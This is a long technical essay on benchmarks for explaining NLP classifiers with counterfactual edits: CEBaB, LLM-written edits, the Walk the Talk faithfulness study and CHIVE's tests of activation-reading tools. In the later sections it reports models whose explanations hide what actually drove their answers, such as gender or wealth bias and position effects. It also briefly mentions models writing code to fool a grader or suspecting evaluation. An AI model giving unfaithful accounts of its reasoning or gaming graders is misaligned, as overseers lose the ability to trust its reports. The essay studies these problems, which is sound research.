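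In both projects, the editors were given an outcome to reach, such as a favourable review, and mostly chose what to change. To measure the effect of a concept, editors must instead be given one named concept to change and no target for the overall verdict.

### Building CEBaB

CEBaB is a benchmark of restaurant reviews that people edited. To build it, Abraham and colleagues picked 2,299 reviews, covering 1,084 restaurants, that diners had posted in 2010 on OpenTable, a restaurant booking site. They chose four concepts: food, service, ambiance and noise. Each concept can be positive, negative, or unknown if the text doesn't express it.

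The work had three phases. In the editing phase, a worker received a review and a goal, such as making the food negative, and rewrote the review as if only that aspect of the evening had been different. For the goal "unknown", the worker hid what the review revealed about the concept. Early in 2022, 183 workers wrote 12,790 edited versions, which brought the total to 15,089 texts. In the validation phase, five workers labelled the concepts in each text. In the rating phase, five workers gave each text between one and five stars. A label or rating counts as the majority if at least three of the five workers chose it.

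The benchmark's unit is the edit pair, two texts that come from the same original and have different labels for exactly one concept. Abraham and colleagues publish a random sample that includes this pair:

| Text | Five labels for food | Majority | Five star ratings | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The food was average, but the service was terrible." | three negative, one unknown, one positive | negative | 2 from three workers, 3 from two | 2 |
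| "The food was above average, but the service was terrible." | five positive | positive | 3 from four workers, 2 from one | 3 |

For a classifier that predicts stars, the reference effect of such a pair is the change in the probability of each of the five ratings. Abraham and colleagues used the human ratings to train the classifiers and to compare people's reactions with the classifiers', but not to calculate this effect.

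The concept labels do matter, because they determine which change a pair of texts can test. "Average" food counts as negative here only because three of the five workers labeled it negative. If one of the three had chosen "unknown", the original would have had no majority label for food, and the pair could not have been used to test the change from negative to positive.

Adding the published counts across all splits gives 9,768 edit pairs. Some pair an original with an edit, and others pair two edits. Of these 9,768 pairs, food accounts for 3,505 and noise for 1,613.

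### How often the edits succeed

Abraham and colleagues report that 99% of the edits have a majority label that matches the editor's goal, and 88% of the texts have a majority star rating. In 642 cases, workers had checked texts they had written themselves. The researchers kept those workers' labels because removing them would have affected only 24 majorities.

The 99% is hard to reconcile with the data. Hugging Face, a site for sharing datasets and models, hosts a simplified copy of CEBaB. The first 16 reviews in its training set have 83 edits, and 14 of those edits have a majority label other than the one the editor was aiming for. One worker, asked to make the noise level positive, turned a complaint about gift cheques into praise and didn't mention noise. The sample is small, and it is skewed towards failures because Abraham and colleagues put every group of texts with an ambiguous label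 into the training set. Even so, 14 failures in 83 edits would be very unlikely if the failure rate were 1%. The 99% may instead be the share of all concept labels that have any majority, whether or not it matches a goal, which is about 98.6% in the published totals.

Abraham and colleagues pair texts by the validators' labels, not the editors' goals, which reduces the harm from failed edits. The praise for the gift cheques has the same four labels as the original complaint, so those two texts don't form a pair.

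A more serious problem is that validators label only the four concepts, so they can't catch a change in anything else. The published sample includes the pair "We hated our afternoon at Shorebreak!" and "We loved our afternoon at Shorebreak!" In CEBaB this counts as a change in ambiance from negative to unknown, and the majority rating goes from one star to five. On average, the same change in ambiance raises the human rating by 0.91 stars. The diner's overall verdict is not among the four concepts, so a pair can reverse it and still pass validation. An explanation method that correctly estimates a modest effect of ambiance on the classifier will probably have a large error on such a pair.

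### Two editors with the same goal

In 176 cases, two edits start from the same original and have the same goal. These pairs indicate how much the reference depends on the wording an editor happened to choose. In 132 of these pairs, both versions have a majority rating, and the two ratings mostly differ by at most one star. The differences are smaller for average ratings.

Abraham and colleagues conclude that the noise has no major impact on the final rating. But one star is a lot compared with the effects the benchmark measures. Changing the ambiance from negative to positive raises the human rating by 0.93 stars on average, and removing a favourable remark about noise lowers it by 0.47. Some of the disagreement comes from the raters rather than the editors and doesn't enter the reference. The reference depends on how far the explained model's outputs differ between the two versions, which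 could be more or less than the human ratings imply.

Noise of this kind raises every method's error distance. Let e be the effect that an average editor's version would show, m the effect that an explanation method estimates, and η the deviation caused by one editor's wording. If the deviations average to zero and have nothing to do with the explanation method, then

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert (e+\eta)-m \rVert^2 = \lVert e-m \rVert^2 + \mathbb{E}\,\lVert \eta \rVert^2$$

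If the typical deviation is 0.4, a perfect explanation, with m equal to e, has a typical error of 0.4 instead of zero. An explanation that is off by 0.3 has a typical error of √(0.09 + 0.16), or 0.5. The better explanation still has the lower error on average, but the gap has shrunk from 0.3 to 0.1, so the benchmark needs more pairs to detect it. Nobody can tell how much of an error of 0.7, for example, comes from the explanation method.

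This is probably worse for texts longer than CEBaB's short reviews. Kaushik and colleagues gave each film review to two workers and compared the positions at which they replaced or inserted words. Of the positions changed by at least one worker, 25.5% on average were changed by both. The figure was 41.6% for reviews of up to 50 words and punctuation marks, and 16.2% for the longest reviews, which had just over 300. This overlap is only indirect evidence, because two editors can change different words and still produce the same effect on a classifier. But a long document does give editors more ways to reach the same goal.

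### Keeping siblings apart

Abraham and colleagues keep all the texts that come from one original in the same part of the data, so that no model is trained on an edited version of a test review. They also provide two training sets. The inclusive set has all 11,728 training texts, and the exclusive set has 1,755, one for each original.

The exclusive set avoids including siblings together because a classifier that sees the same review with good food and with bad food, along with the two star ratings, can learn the effect of food directly from the comparison. Classifiers outside the laboratory rarely have such pairs, so explaining one trained on them would be an unrealistic test. An explanation method that learned from siblings would have an even more direct advantage, since its task is to estimate the differences between them.

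Training on the exclusive set instead of the inclusive one, which is almost seven times as large, lowers accuracy only slightly. BERT, a small language model that Google released in 2018, scored 0.70 at predicting star ratings after training on the exclusive set and 0.73 after training on the inclusive one, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

Information may still leak from the training data to the test data, because the same worker may have written edits in both. To see whether editors have recognisable styles, Abraham and colleagues trained a model to identify which of ten workers had written a text. It was right 14% of the time, compared with 10% for random guesses.

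### Published methods against a simple baseline

For the main experiment, Abraham and colleagues trained BERT on the exclusive set to predict a review's star rating, and repeated the training five times with different random starting points. They then compared the reference effects with the estimates of six published explanation methods:

- CONEXP compares the classifier's average outputs on reviews with different values of a concept, the simple comparison that confounders distort.
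- S-Learner fits a simple statistical model that predicts the classifier's output from the four concept values, then changes one value in that model and takes the difference.
- TCAV is the sensitivity measure that Goyal and colleagues applied to their coloured bars.
- ConceptSHAP divides the credit for a prediction among the concepts, using a rule from game theory for sharing a payoff among players.
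- INLP removes the information about a concept from the internal representation, as far as linear classifiers can detect it, and compares the outputs before and after.
- CausaLM trains a copy of the language model to forget one concept while it retains another that might be a confounder, and compares the outputs of the two versions.

The baseline was matching, which estimates a concept's effect from an existing text that is similar but has the other value for that concept. Suppose a review describes good food, good service and a noisy room, and the question is how bad food would change the classifier's output. A program picks another diner's review with bad food, good service and a noisy room, runs the classifier on it, and subtracts the output for the first review. Abraham and colleagues included matching as a simple standard that a serious explanation method ought to beat.

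The table gives the error distances for BERT, where lower is better. The last column is the mean of the other three. In the random row, the estimate is the difference between two random sets of probabilities.

| Method | What it knows about the change | L2 distance | Cosine distance | Norm difference | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching | direction, predicted concept values | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.44 | 0.62 |
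| S-Learner | direction, predicted concept values | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.64 |
| INLP | neither | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| CONEXP | direction | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| CausaLM | neither | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| TCAV | neither | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Random | neither | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.87 |
| ConceptSHAP | neither | 1.25 | 1.11 | 0.56 | 0.97 |

Abraham and colleagues conclude that the matching baseline performed best, which is a fair summary, although it did not lead on every metric. Matching was clearly ahead on norm difference. On cosine distance it tied with INLP, since the gap of 0.02 is within the variation between training runs, and S-Learner was close behind. S-Learner had the lowest L2 distance. Results also varied with the model being explained. INLP's cosine distance was 0.59 for BERT but 1.00, no better than random, for GPT-2. When BERT only had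 to classify reviews as good or bad, matching had an L2 distance of 0.19, well below S-Learner's 0.31.

Matching and S-Learner probably err in different ways. Matching subtracts the outputs for two real reviews, much as the reference does, so its estimates tend to be about the right size. But the other diner's review also differs in ways unrelated to the four concepts, and those differences add to the L2 distance. S-Learner averages over many reviews, which removes much of this variation but also tends to make its estimates too small.

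The comparison is also uneven because the methods had different amounts of information. Matching and S-Learner receive the direction of the change, for example from good food to bad, and predictions of all four concept values in the review. CONEXP receives only the old and new values of the changed concept. The other four methods receive neither the direction nor the concept values. INLP and CausaLM can properly estimate only the effect of removing a concept, not of changing it from good to bad.

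A method that isn't given the direction of a change can score badly on cosine distance for that reason alone. The reference effects of a change and its reverse point in opposite directions. If a method gives the same estimate for both, its cosine distances are 1 − cos θ and 1 + cos θ, where θ is the angle between the estimate and one of the effects. These average 1, however well the method has found the concept inside the classifier. TCAV's score of 1.00 may therefore reflect the question it was built to answer more than its quality. INLP did well on cosine distance without being given the direction, which makes its result for BERT more impressive than its place in the table suggests.

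The programs that predict the concept values were trained on labels that people supplied for CEBaB. Anyone who wants to use this kind of matching on a new kind of text first has to get such labels.

The experiment shows that four methods with access to the classifier's weights or training gained little from that access. Anyone who proposes a more elaborate method now has to show that it beats a lookup among existing reviews.

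### The review the diner would have written

Double edits can reveal only how editors differ. If all editors share a habit, both versions will reflect it, and averaging won't remove it. The main objection to human edits is that editors do share a habit. As instructed, they change only what the text says about the food.

The individual concept effect, as formally defined, also includes the consequences of the change. An edit that changes only the food quality captures this effect only if food quality influences nothing else the diner writes. Toker and colleagues point out that CEBaB's causal graph is simple, with four concepts and no hierarchy among them. In practice, a bad meal can also worsen a diner's view of the staff and the room.

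Some of the edited reviews look like texts that no diner would have written. In one original on Hugging Face, a guest praises a "GREAT" waiter and ends by thanking the restaurant. The edited version calls the waiter "DREADFUL" but still thanks the restaurant. Someone who had a dreadful waiter would surely have ended the review differently. The edited review's median rating stays at four stars.

Other editors also changed parts of the review that the edit would affect. One review begins "We loved our lunch at Chops" and calls the food wonderful. The editor asked to make the opinion of the food negative called it disappointing and also changed "loved" to "hated", and the median rating fell from five stars to one. Changing "loved" breaks the instruction to hold everything else constant, but it may be correct under the formal definition, because disappointing food is a good reason to hate a lunch.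 CEBaB contains both kinds of edit, so its reference mixes the effect of changing the food alone with the effect of changing the food and its consequences.

Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022) make the related complaint in *NeuroCounterfactuals* that small edits produce simplistic changes, whether people or programs write them. They propose looser rewrites that stay similar to the original but may change much more of it. They wanted training data, where variety helps. In a reference, variety would reduce control, because every additional change is another possible cause of the model's response. CEBaB's edits are not always small, though. The share of characters that editors changed clusters around 28% and 77%. Adding or cutting a sentence changes much of a short review, even if the editor leaves the other concepts alone.

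Toker and colleagues argue that a benchmark built on human edits tests how well a method imitates human editing. They say this is why edits by language models did well on CEBaB but poorly on their own benchmark, LIBERTy.

That goes too far, because the difference between the classifier's outputs for the two texts is an exact measurement of its behavior, no matter who wrote the second text or how unlikely a diner would have been to write it. Human-edited pairs therefore measure how the output changes when somebody rewrites what the review says about the food and tries to leave the rest alone. This is the right measurement for some purposes. For example, someone who wants to know whether a hiring model reacts to an applicant's stated age needs the rest of the application to stay the same. But Toker and colleagues are right that these pairs only approximate how the output would have changed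 if the diner had had a different evening. An explanation method that correctly estimates that broader effect can lose points on CEBaB as a result.

Texts edited by people also seem more realistic than texts with missing words, because the originals are real reviews and the edited versions remain readable. Gardner and colleagues tested this for their own edits by having researchers classify film reviews that other researchers had edited. The researchers classified 94.3% of the originals and 93.9% of the edited versions correctly, while BERT's accuracy fell from 93.8% to 84.2%. The edits therefore made the task harder for the model without making the texts noticeably harder for people.

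Readable texts can still be unusual. Kaushik and colleagues trained their small network on rewritten film reviews, and it correctly classified 89.1% of other rewritten reviews but only 62.5% of the originals. A network trained on originals was less accurate on originals, at 79.3%, than the first network was on rewritten reviews. Editors apparently signal a verdict more narrowly and predictably than the original reviewers, so part of an explained model's response to an edited text may be a response to how editors write.

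CEBaB's realism is also limited to a narrow range of text. The reviews cover American restaurants in a single year, and Abraham and colleagues did not try to represent cuisines or regions evenly. They endorse using the dataset only for sentiment analysis experiments and for assessing explanation methods.

### The bill

Abraham and colleagues paid 25 cents for each edit, and 35 cents for each batch of ten items in the validation and rating phases. They don't publish a total, but arithmetic gives a rough one:

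| Phase | Calculation | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| Editing | 12,790 edits × $0.25 | $3,200 |
| Rating | 15,089 texts × 5 ratings ÷ 10 × $0.35 | $2,600 |
| Validation | 46,653 concept labels × 5 workers ÷ 10 × $0.35 | $8,200 |

The validation figure is the least certain because it assumes that each item in a batch was one concept in one text. If workers labelled all the concepts in a text as a single item, validation would have cost about as much as rating. Amazon's fees and the researchers' time are extra.

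On the higher estimate, the workers were paid about $14,000, or $1.43 for each of the 9,768 edit pairs, and well over half of that went to checking the concepts. Anyone building a cheaper benchmark could spend less on ratings if the explained model has already learned its task elsewhere, because the reference needs only the model's outputs. Cutting spending on validation would be risky, since so many edits seem to miss their goal.

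Longer texts cost more to edit. Kaushik and colleagues paid 65 cents for each revision and 15 cents for each check, spending a total of $10,778.14 on film reviews and sentence pairs. Revising a film review took about five minutes, so editors earned about $7.80 an hour. A CEBaB editor would have had to finish an edit in just under two minutes to earn the same hourly rate.

Experts are slower to recruit and more expensive. Gardner and colleagues needed one to three minutes per edit for most of their datasets. At that rate, 12,790 edits would take one expert between 210 and 640 hours. Edits to sentences for a grammar task took 15 minutes each.

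Researchers pay these costs only once per collection of texts. They can test any number of new classifiers and explanation methods on CEBaB's pairs of restaurant reviews, paying only to run them. But those pairs can't show how a model reacts to a symptom in a patient's notes or a gap in a CV. Each new kind of document needs its own editors and validators, and those working on medical notes would need to know some medicine.

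## Can a language model write the edits instead?

A language model can edit a restaurant review in seconds so that it calls the pasta bad instead of good, and it can edit a patient's notes just as easily. Researchers have used such edits in two ways, which are easy to confuse because the edited text may be identical in both.

Some work uses a language model's edits to produce the explanation being scored, and other work uses them to produce the reference. In the first case, a program uses a language model to rewrite the review, runs the classifier on both versions and reports the change in output as its estimate of the effect of food quality. A benchmark scores this estimate against a reference from another source, such as an edit by a person. In the second case, the benchmark treats the change in output after the language model's edit as the right answer and scores other explanations against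 it.

### Edits as explanations

In *Faithful Explanations of Black-Box NLP Models Using LLM-Generated Counterfactuals*, Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2023) tested model-written edits as explanations on CEBaB, the restaurant reviews that people edited. They started from a causal graph, a diagram of which concepts influence which others, and used it to derive a prompt that names the concept to change and the confounders to leave alone.

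The prompt can also include instructions for handling mediators. In one of their examples, a patient writes to a doctor about a bad cough and a sore throat. Heavy coughing can cause a sore throat, so the sore throat is a possible mediator. An edit that removes the cough can keep the sore throat, to measure the cough's direct effect on a diagnostic classifier, or let the throat recover too, to measure the total effect. CEBaB's human edits mix the two. A prompt can ask for one or the other, but the language model may not comply.

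Writing a new text for every estimate is slow, so Gat and colleagues also trained a faster matching method. ChatGPT writes edits only during training, when a small model learns to place each review close to its own correct edits, a little further from other diners' reviews with the right concept values, further still from edits that changed the wrong concept, and furthest from everything else. After training, a program looks up the nearest existing review that has the new concept value, which is up to 1,000 times faster than generating an edit.

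The table gives the error distances on CEBaB, averaged over five explained models, 24 concept changes and the three distance measures. Lower is better. In the last column, each estimate is an average over ten edits or ten matched reviews.

| Method | One text | Ten texts |
|---|---|---|
| Edits by T5, a small model trained on human edits | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| Edits by ChatGPT, three examples in the prompt | 0.30 | 0.28 |
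| Edits by ChatGPT, no examples | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Trained matching | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| CEBaB's matching baseline | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| Random review with the new concept value | 0.66 | 0.54 |

Generated edits have about half the error of the baseline that had beaten the published methods in CEBaB. The small T5 model's slight lead over ChatGPT is harder to interpret, because T5 was trained on edits by the same pool of workers who wrote the reference and may have learned their habits as well as their skill.

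Matching's main problem is a lack of good candidates. When Gat and colleagues added the human-written edits to the candidate reviews, the error fell to 0.09, so matching picks the right text when there is one. In the last row, averaging over ten random reviews does almost as well as using the single best match, which shows how much of the error comes from the wording of individual texts.

Gat and colleagues also prove that explanations based on approximate counterfactuals always put average concept effects in the right order if the explained model's average output is the same for the approximate texts as under the true intervention. For any method that uses only observed data, they show how to construct a case, by adding a hidden confounder, in which it gets the order wrong. Whether ChatGPT's edits meet the condition for counterfactuals has to be tested empirically.

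Toker and colleagues object that the generated edits do well on CEBaB by imitating human editors. But if ChatGPT's edits and human edits change a classifier's output in similar ways, a language model might be used to write the reference instead of people.

### When the same kind of edit fills both roles

Gat and colleagues drew that conclusion and built a second benchmark without human editors. It consists of tweets about five subjects, including abortion and climate change, and the models being explained classify each tweet's stance. The concepts are the writer's age, gender and job. GPT-4 rewrote 70% of the tweets to suit an assigned writer, then wrote the counterfactuals that serve as the reference. The explanations scored on the benchmark again included ChatGPT's edits.

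This design is circular, because closely related language models write both the explanation and the answer key. In one test example, GPT-4 turned a teenager's tweet into a farmer's by replacing "OMG" with "Gosh" and placing the writer in the fields. If ChatGPT has the same stereotype of a farmer, its edit will change the classifier's output in the same way, and the benchmark will count the shared stereotype as accuracy.

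A little algebra shows how this favours the wrong explanation. Let e be the true effect of changing the concept and nothing else, b the extra effect of a habit that both editors share, and u and v the effects of accidental wording in the two edits. Then

$$\text{explanation} = e + b + u \qquad \text{reference} = e + b + v \qquad \text{error} = \lVert u - v \rVert$$

The shared habit b cancels out of the biased explanation's error, but a perfect explanation, which reports e exactly, has an error of ‖b + v‖. If b has a length of 0.3 and the accidents are independent with a typical length of 0.1, the typical error is about 0.14 for the biased explanation and 0.32 for the perfect one. Collecting more pairs doesn't help, because the habit is present in every pair.

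On the tweets, ChatGPT's edits had an average error of 0.39, compared with 0.59 for trained matching and 0.66 for random matches. Gat and colleagues point out that a model also wrote the reference. These numbers don't measure how much of ChatGPT's lead comes from similarities in how models write, but generated edits also beat matching on CEBaB, where people wrote the reference.

Circularity didn't make the test easy, either. For a classifier trained on GPT-4's own stance labels, ChatGPT's edits were not much better than random matches, with a cosine distance of 0.74 compared with 0.85. This classifier reacted only weakly to the writer's age, gender and job, so incidental wording probably determined much of the direction of its response.

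The bias arises only when an explanation method tends to make the same kinds of edits as those in the reference. Prose explanations involve no editing, so they are less exposed to it.

### Comparing edits with what a model writes about itself

Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, used model-written edits to check prose explanations. In their opening example, they ask GPT-3.5 whether a 54-year-old man or a 26-year-old woman is better qualified to be a nurse. It chose the woman in 74% of 100 trials, and its explanations cited age, skills and character but never gender. When the researchers swapped the genders and changed nothing else, it chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time, and its explanations still never mentioned gender.

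The researchers use GPT-4o to list the concepts in each question, such as the applicants' ages, and to propose other values for them. GPT-4o then rewrites the question once for each change, with instructions to leave the rest unchanged. Each edit either replaces a value or removes the information. The researchers collect 50 responses to every version, each with an answer and an explanation.

The size of a concept's effect is the average divergence between the answers before and after the edits:

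$$\mathrm{CE}(x, C) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{C}'|}\sum_{c' \in \mathcal{C}'} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P(Y \mid x_{c \to c'}) \,\Vert\, P(Y \mid x)\big)$$

Here x is the question, Y the answer, and 𝒞′ the set of alternative values for the concept C. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two sets of answer probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more. It is never negative, so it measures the size of a concept's effect but not its direction.

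Fifty responses give a noisy estimate of these probabilities. Matton and colleagues therefore fit one Bayesian hierarchical model to the whole dataset, assuming that concepts of the same kind have effects of similar size. If gender strongly affects the answers to several hiring questions, the model assigns a higher probability to a large effect on the next one, in either direction.

GPT-4o also reads the explanations and records how often they imply that each concept influenced the answer. The faithfulness score is the correlation between these rates and the measured effects, again estimated with some pooling across questions. A score near 1 means the explanations mostly cite the concepts that affect the answer and omit the others.

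One question describes a rich man and a low-income man helping at a bake sale. The low-income man asks for help with the measurements, and the rich man double-checks the oven. The model has to say who is generally incompetent, with "undetermined" as an option. These are the results for GPT-4o as the explained model:

| Concept | Measured effect | Share of explanations citing it |
|---|---|---|
| What the men were doing | 0.03 | 100% |
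| The event they signed up for | 0.03 | 0% |
| Their wealth | 0.64 | 0% |

The simple correlation between the two columns is −0.50. After pooling, the published score is −0.34, with a 90% interval from −0.92 to 0.28. Three concepts are too few for a firm conclusion about one question, but the pattern is clear. GPT-4o almost always answered "undetermined" and cited the ambiguity of the men's actions. When the editor removed the men's wealth from the question, GPT-4o often chose the man who asked for help. Matton and colleagues suggest that safety training makes the model decline when a question mentions social identity, and that its explanations hide this. They found this pattern in many of the questions, along with cases in which the explanations hid social bias.

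Across 30 questions designed to elicit social bias, the scores were 0.75 for GPT-3.5, 0.62 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.56 for GPT-4o. Across 30 medical exam questions, they were 0.50, 0.30 and 0.34. Surprisingly, GPT-3.5, the oldest model, had the highest score on both sets, but the ranking could easily be luck because the 90% intervals are very wide. On the bias questions, the intervals run from 0.42 to 1.00 for GPT-3.5 and from 0.24 to 0.86 for GPT-4o.

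The individual cases are more informative than the averages. In one exam question, a young woman collapses at cheerleading practice and arrives at the hospital alert but refusing food. Her mental state on arrival affected Claude's answer more than any other concept, with an effect of 0.32, but none of Claude's explanations mentioned it. They always cited her vital signs, which had an effect of 0.07.

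GPT-4o chooses the concepts, writes the edits and interprets the explanations in this study, and it is also one of the three models being explained. It never had the highest score, so its other roles didn't obviously bias the results in its favour. But if it fails to list a concept, no edit will test that concept.

### Impossible patients and unnecessary changes

Matton and colleagues assume that each concept can change without affecting the others, and they acknowledge that the method can fail when concepts are correlated. On the exam questions, they only removed information, because it is hard to judge what a small change in a clinical value implies. They also acknowledge that GPT-4o's edits sometimes contain errors.

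Mayne and colleagues applied the same approach to records of breast cancer patients and report that it produced medically inconsistent counterfactuals. This could happen because the records give both a patient's age and whether she has reached menopause, so an edit that changes only a premenopausal woman's age, to 75, describes a medically implausible patient. The explained model may then be responding to the contradiction. Mayne and colleagues also object to changing one concept at a time, because an explanation may be about how several concepts act together.

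*CEval* (Nguyen, Seifert and Schlötterer, 2024) compared automatic edits of ordinary text with human ones. Each editor had to flip the verdict of a film review with as few changes as possible. The human edits came from Kaushik and colleagues' crowd workers and Gardner and colleagues' experts. The automatic edits came from Llama 2, given a simple prompt with one example, and from MICE, GBDA and CREST, three specialised programs that take older approaches. Nguyen and colleagues counted how often the edits changed a BERT classifier's verdict and how many tokens (words or parts of words) differed in the successful edits. GPT-3.5 graded the writing from 1 to 5.

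| Editor | Verdict flipped | Tokens changed | Writing grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers | 85% | 25.0 | 2.93 |
| Experts | 81% | 29.3 | 2.96 |
| Llama 2 | 70% | 73.9 | 3.14 |
| MICE | 100% | 38.5 | 2.77 |
| GBDA | 97% | 46.1 | 2.30 |
| CREST | 71% | 70.5 | 2.27 |

Llama 2 wrote fluently but changed about three times as many tokens as the crowd workers and flipped fewer verdicts. The gap in flips was wider on pairs of sentences, where Llama 2 flipped 39% and the crowd workers 75%. For a reference, the unnecessary changes are the bigger worry, because they reduce control over what differs between the original and the edit. Llama 2 dates from 2023, and a current model with a careful prompt would probably do better, but its edits would still need checking for both problems.

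The writing grades may also be biased. GPT-3.5 graded Llama 2's text higher than the text of both human groups, and so did Mistral-7B, another language model that Nguyen and colleagues used as a grader. They suggest that bias in such graders deserves further study. If one language model writes a benchmark's edits and another checks their quality, high grades may only reflect a bias toward text written by language models.

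A reference should show how much a classifier's output changes when a text is edited to describe worse food, even if the output hardly changes, so a high flip rate isn't desirable. MICE and GBDA check the classifier's output as they edit and keep editing until the verdict changes. This is useful for finding the classifier's weak points, but not for building a reference.

### Measured outcomes as labels

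CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits) still has a language model write the edits, but it takes the right answers from how the explained model then behaves. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues introduced it in *Would this change your answer?* (August 2026) to explain odd behaviour that nobody planted. Most of this behaviour was in response to prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations.

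CHIVE starts by sampling 30 responses from the explained model to each of several thousand prompts. Claude Opus 4.6 screens them for unexpected behaviour that occurs in at least 30% of the responses to a prompt. For each case it writes a yes-or-no question that defines the behaviour, and this question stays fixed.

In one case, a user asked Gemma 3 27B to explain an animation script containing a function called randomNum, with parameters named max and min. The function multiplies a random fraction by max, rounds down and adds min, so with the values 10 and 2 it returns whole numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma's explanation gave the range as 2 to 9, and 26 of its 30 responses misdescribed the range.

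An agent, again Opus 4.6, then investigates by editing the prompt. After each edit, it collects 30 new responses, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 answers the fixed question for each one. An investigation contains 5 to 15 such experiments, with 10 to 15 in the runs that supply evaluation data. When the agent renamed the parameters to a and b, the error occurred in only 1 of 30 responses. With "upper" and "lower", it occurred in 57%. Showing the function without the rest of the script left the rate at 93%, so the surrounding code wasn't causing the error. Adding a comment that stated what the two parameters do only reduced the rate to 73%. The agent concluded that parameter names suggesting a range cause Gemma's error.

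Finally, a judge reads the experiments and scores how well they support the conclusion, from 1 to 10. Karvonen and colleagues take five scores and keep investigations with an average of at least 8. They call the judge independent, and it does work separately from the investigator, but both are Opus 4.6 in these runs, so the judge may miss the same errors as the investigator.

Every evaluation label comes from the measured rates, not the written conclusions. Karvonen and colleagues find those conclusions often compelling but expect many to be partly wrong or to miss important causes. For each investigation, they write up to four claims, each stating that a particular edit would change the rate of the behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. A claim counts as true if the edit moved the rate by at least 50 points, and as false if it moved it by at most 15. They drop the edits in between.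 The false claims are hard to dismiss because the investigator thought each idea worth testing.

The gap between 15 and 50 points makes the labels less likely to be wrong by chance. If a behaviour occurs half the time, two batches of 30 responses will typically differ by about 13 points even when the edit has no effect. A 50-point shift is almost four times that.

### Three tools against a transcript

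Karvonen and colleagues used these claims to test three tools that read a model's activations, the internal values it computes while processing text. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. A natural-language autoencoder describes an activation in words. A sparse autoencoder breaks an activation down into features, each with a short description. The researchers chose these tools because they had helped uncover behaviours planted in models by training.

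A predictor, itself a language model, sees the conversation and one claim and estimates the probability that the claim is true. It does this with only the transcript, or with up to five calls to one of the tools. The score, known as AUROC, is the probability that the predictor ranks a randomly chosen true claim above a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. These are the results for 1,294 claims about Gemma 3 27B:

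| What the predictor sees | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool improved on the transcript for any predictor, and two tools made Gemini's predictions clearly worse. Using three predictors matters because Opus models had also found the behaviours and written the edits, which might have given Opus 4.8 an advantage in predicting the outcomes. The result was the same for a second explained model, Qwen3-8B, and for the full set of 4,433 claims about Gemma before quality filters. An overnight search by Claude Fable 5 for better prompts and settings didn't help either. Several of the researchers had helped develop the activation oracles and the natural-language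 autoencoder, so they had no obvious reason to want this outcome.

The tools changed the predictions, but made them worse as often as better. In one case where they made the prediction worse, Gemma had looked up a Twitch channel called "xqc" that the user never mentioned. It had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The natural-language autoencoder described famous streamers, of whom xQc is one, and the predictor wrongly concluded that changing the default would make no difference. More generally, the descriptions usually contained both the edited feature and the behaviour, but not the link between them. Only 3 of the 479 true claims came with a description stating that the feature caused the behaviour.

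Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who can sample the explained model could run the edit directly, so their test is a stand-in for cases where no clean edit exists, such as whether a model suspected that it was being evaluated. They allowed the predictors only to read activations, because changing the prompt or the activations would have let the predictors run something close to the reference experiment. That rule would have excluded the generated edits that performed best on CEBaB. The best achievable score is unknown, since some outcomes may be impossible to predict without running the edit.

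In a blog post, Karvonen and colleagues (2026) add that most of the behaviours are fairly simple, such as coding mistakes, while Anthropic's published safety reports apply the tools to more sophisticated ones, such as code written to fool a grader. They still find the result discouraging, and recommend treating causal claims based on these tools as only suggestive. That recommendation seems right for claims that some feature of a prompt caused a behaviour. The test is less informative about using the tools to notice a suspicious thought in the first place.

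### What the language model still decides

Measured labels don't depend on a language model's judgment of causes, but other parts of the benchmark still depend on language models. Opus selects which behaviours count as unexpected and which edits to try. Sonnet classifies whether each response shows the behaviour, so a measured rate is the rate of Sonnet's yes answers. Other language models filter the claims, keeping only those with a concrete mechanism and an edit that changes one thing and gives the same result when repeated. Of 4,433 claims about Gemma, 1,637 remained after the concreteness filter and a step that balanced true and false claims, and 1,294 remained after the other two filters. The benchmark therefore represents behaviour whose causes are easy to state.

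In a side experiment, Karvonen and colleagues trained models to explain their own behaviour by imitating the investigators' reports. If the written conclusions had been the reference, this training would have looked successful, because all the trained models improved on a check of whether their explanations mentioned the trigger that an investigation had identified. Karvonen and colleagues call this check somewhat circular, because the same pipeline had produced the training data and the answers. When they instead tested whether the explanations helped an observer predict measured outcomes, the explanations helped weak observers but misled strong ones with confident claims that were often wrong.

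The measurements can also show when a model's reasoning is wrong about what caused its answer. Asked to choose two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them, Qwen3-8B chose *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 responses and attributed the choice to the show's fame in its reasoning. When the investigator moved the show from the top of the list to the bottom, Qwen chose it in only 4 of 30. The show's position mattered most, which readers could not have learned from the reasoning.

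### What an investigation costs

Measuring rates takes many responses. One investigation needs roughly 180 to 480 from the explained model, with 30 for the original prompt and 30 for each of 5 to 15 edits. Karvonen and colleagues don't report this total, but their published design implies it. A full evaluation run also begins with 30 responses to each of 4,714 prompts, about 141,000 in all, and most of these prompts lead to no usable investigation.

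The calls to Opus cost about $1.90 per investigation, or $3,300 for a run. For Gemma, that is roughly $2.55 for each claim that survived the filters, excluding the cost of running Gemma. CEBaB's edit pairs cost an estimated $1.43 each, so replacing people with a language model hasn't made the final product cheaper. However, CHIVE's prompts are much longer, and each label is based on 60 responses instead of two classifier outputs.

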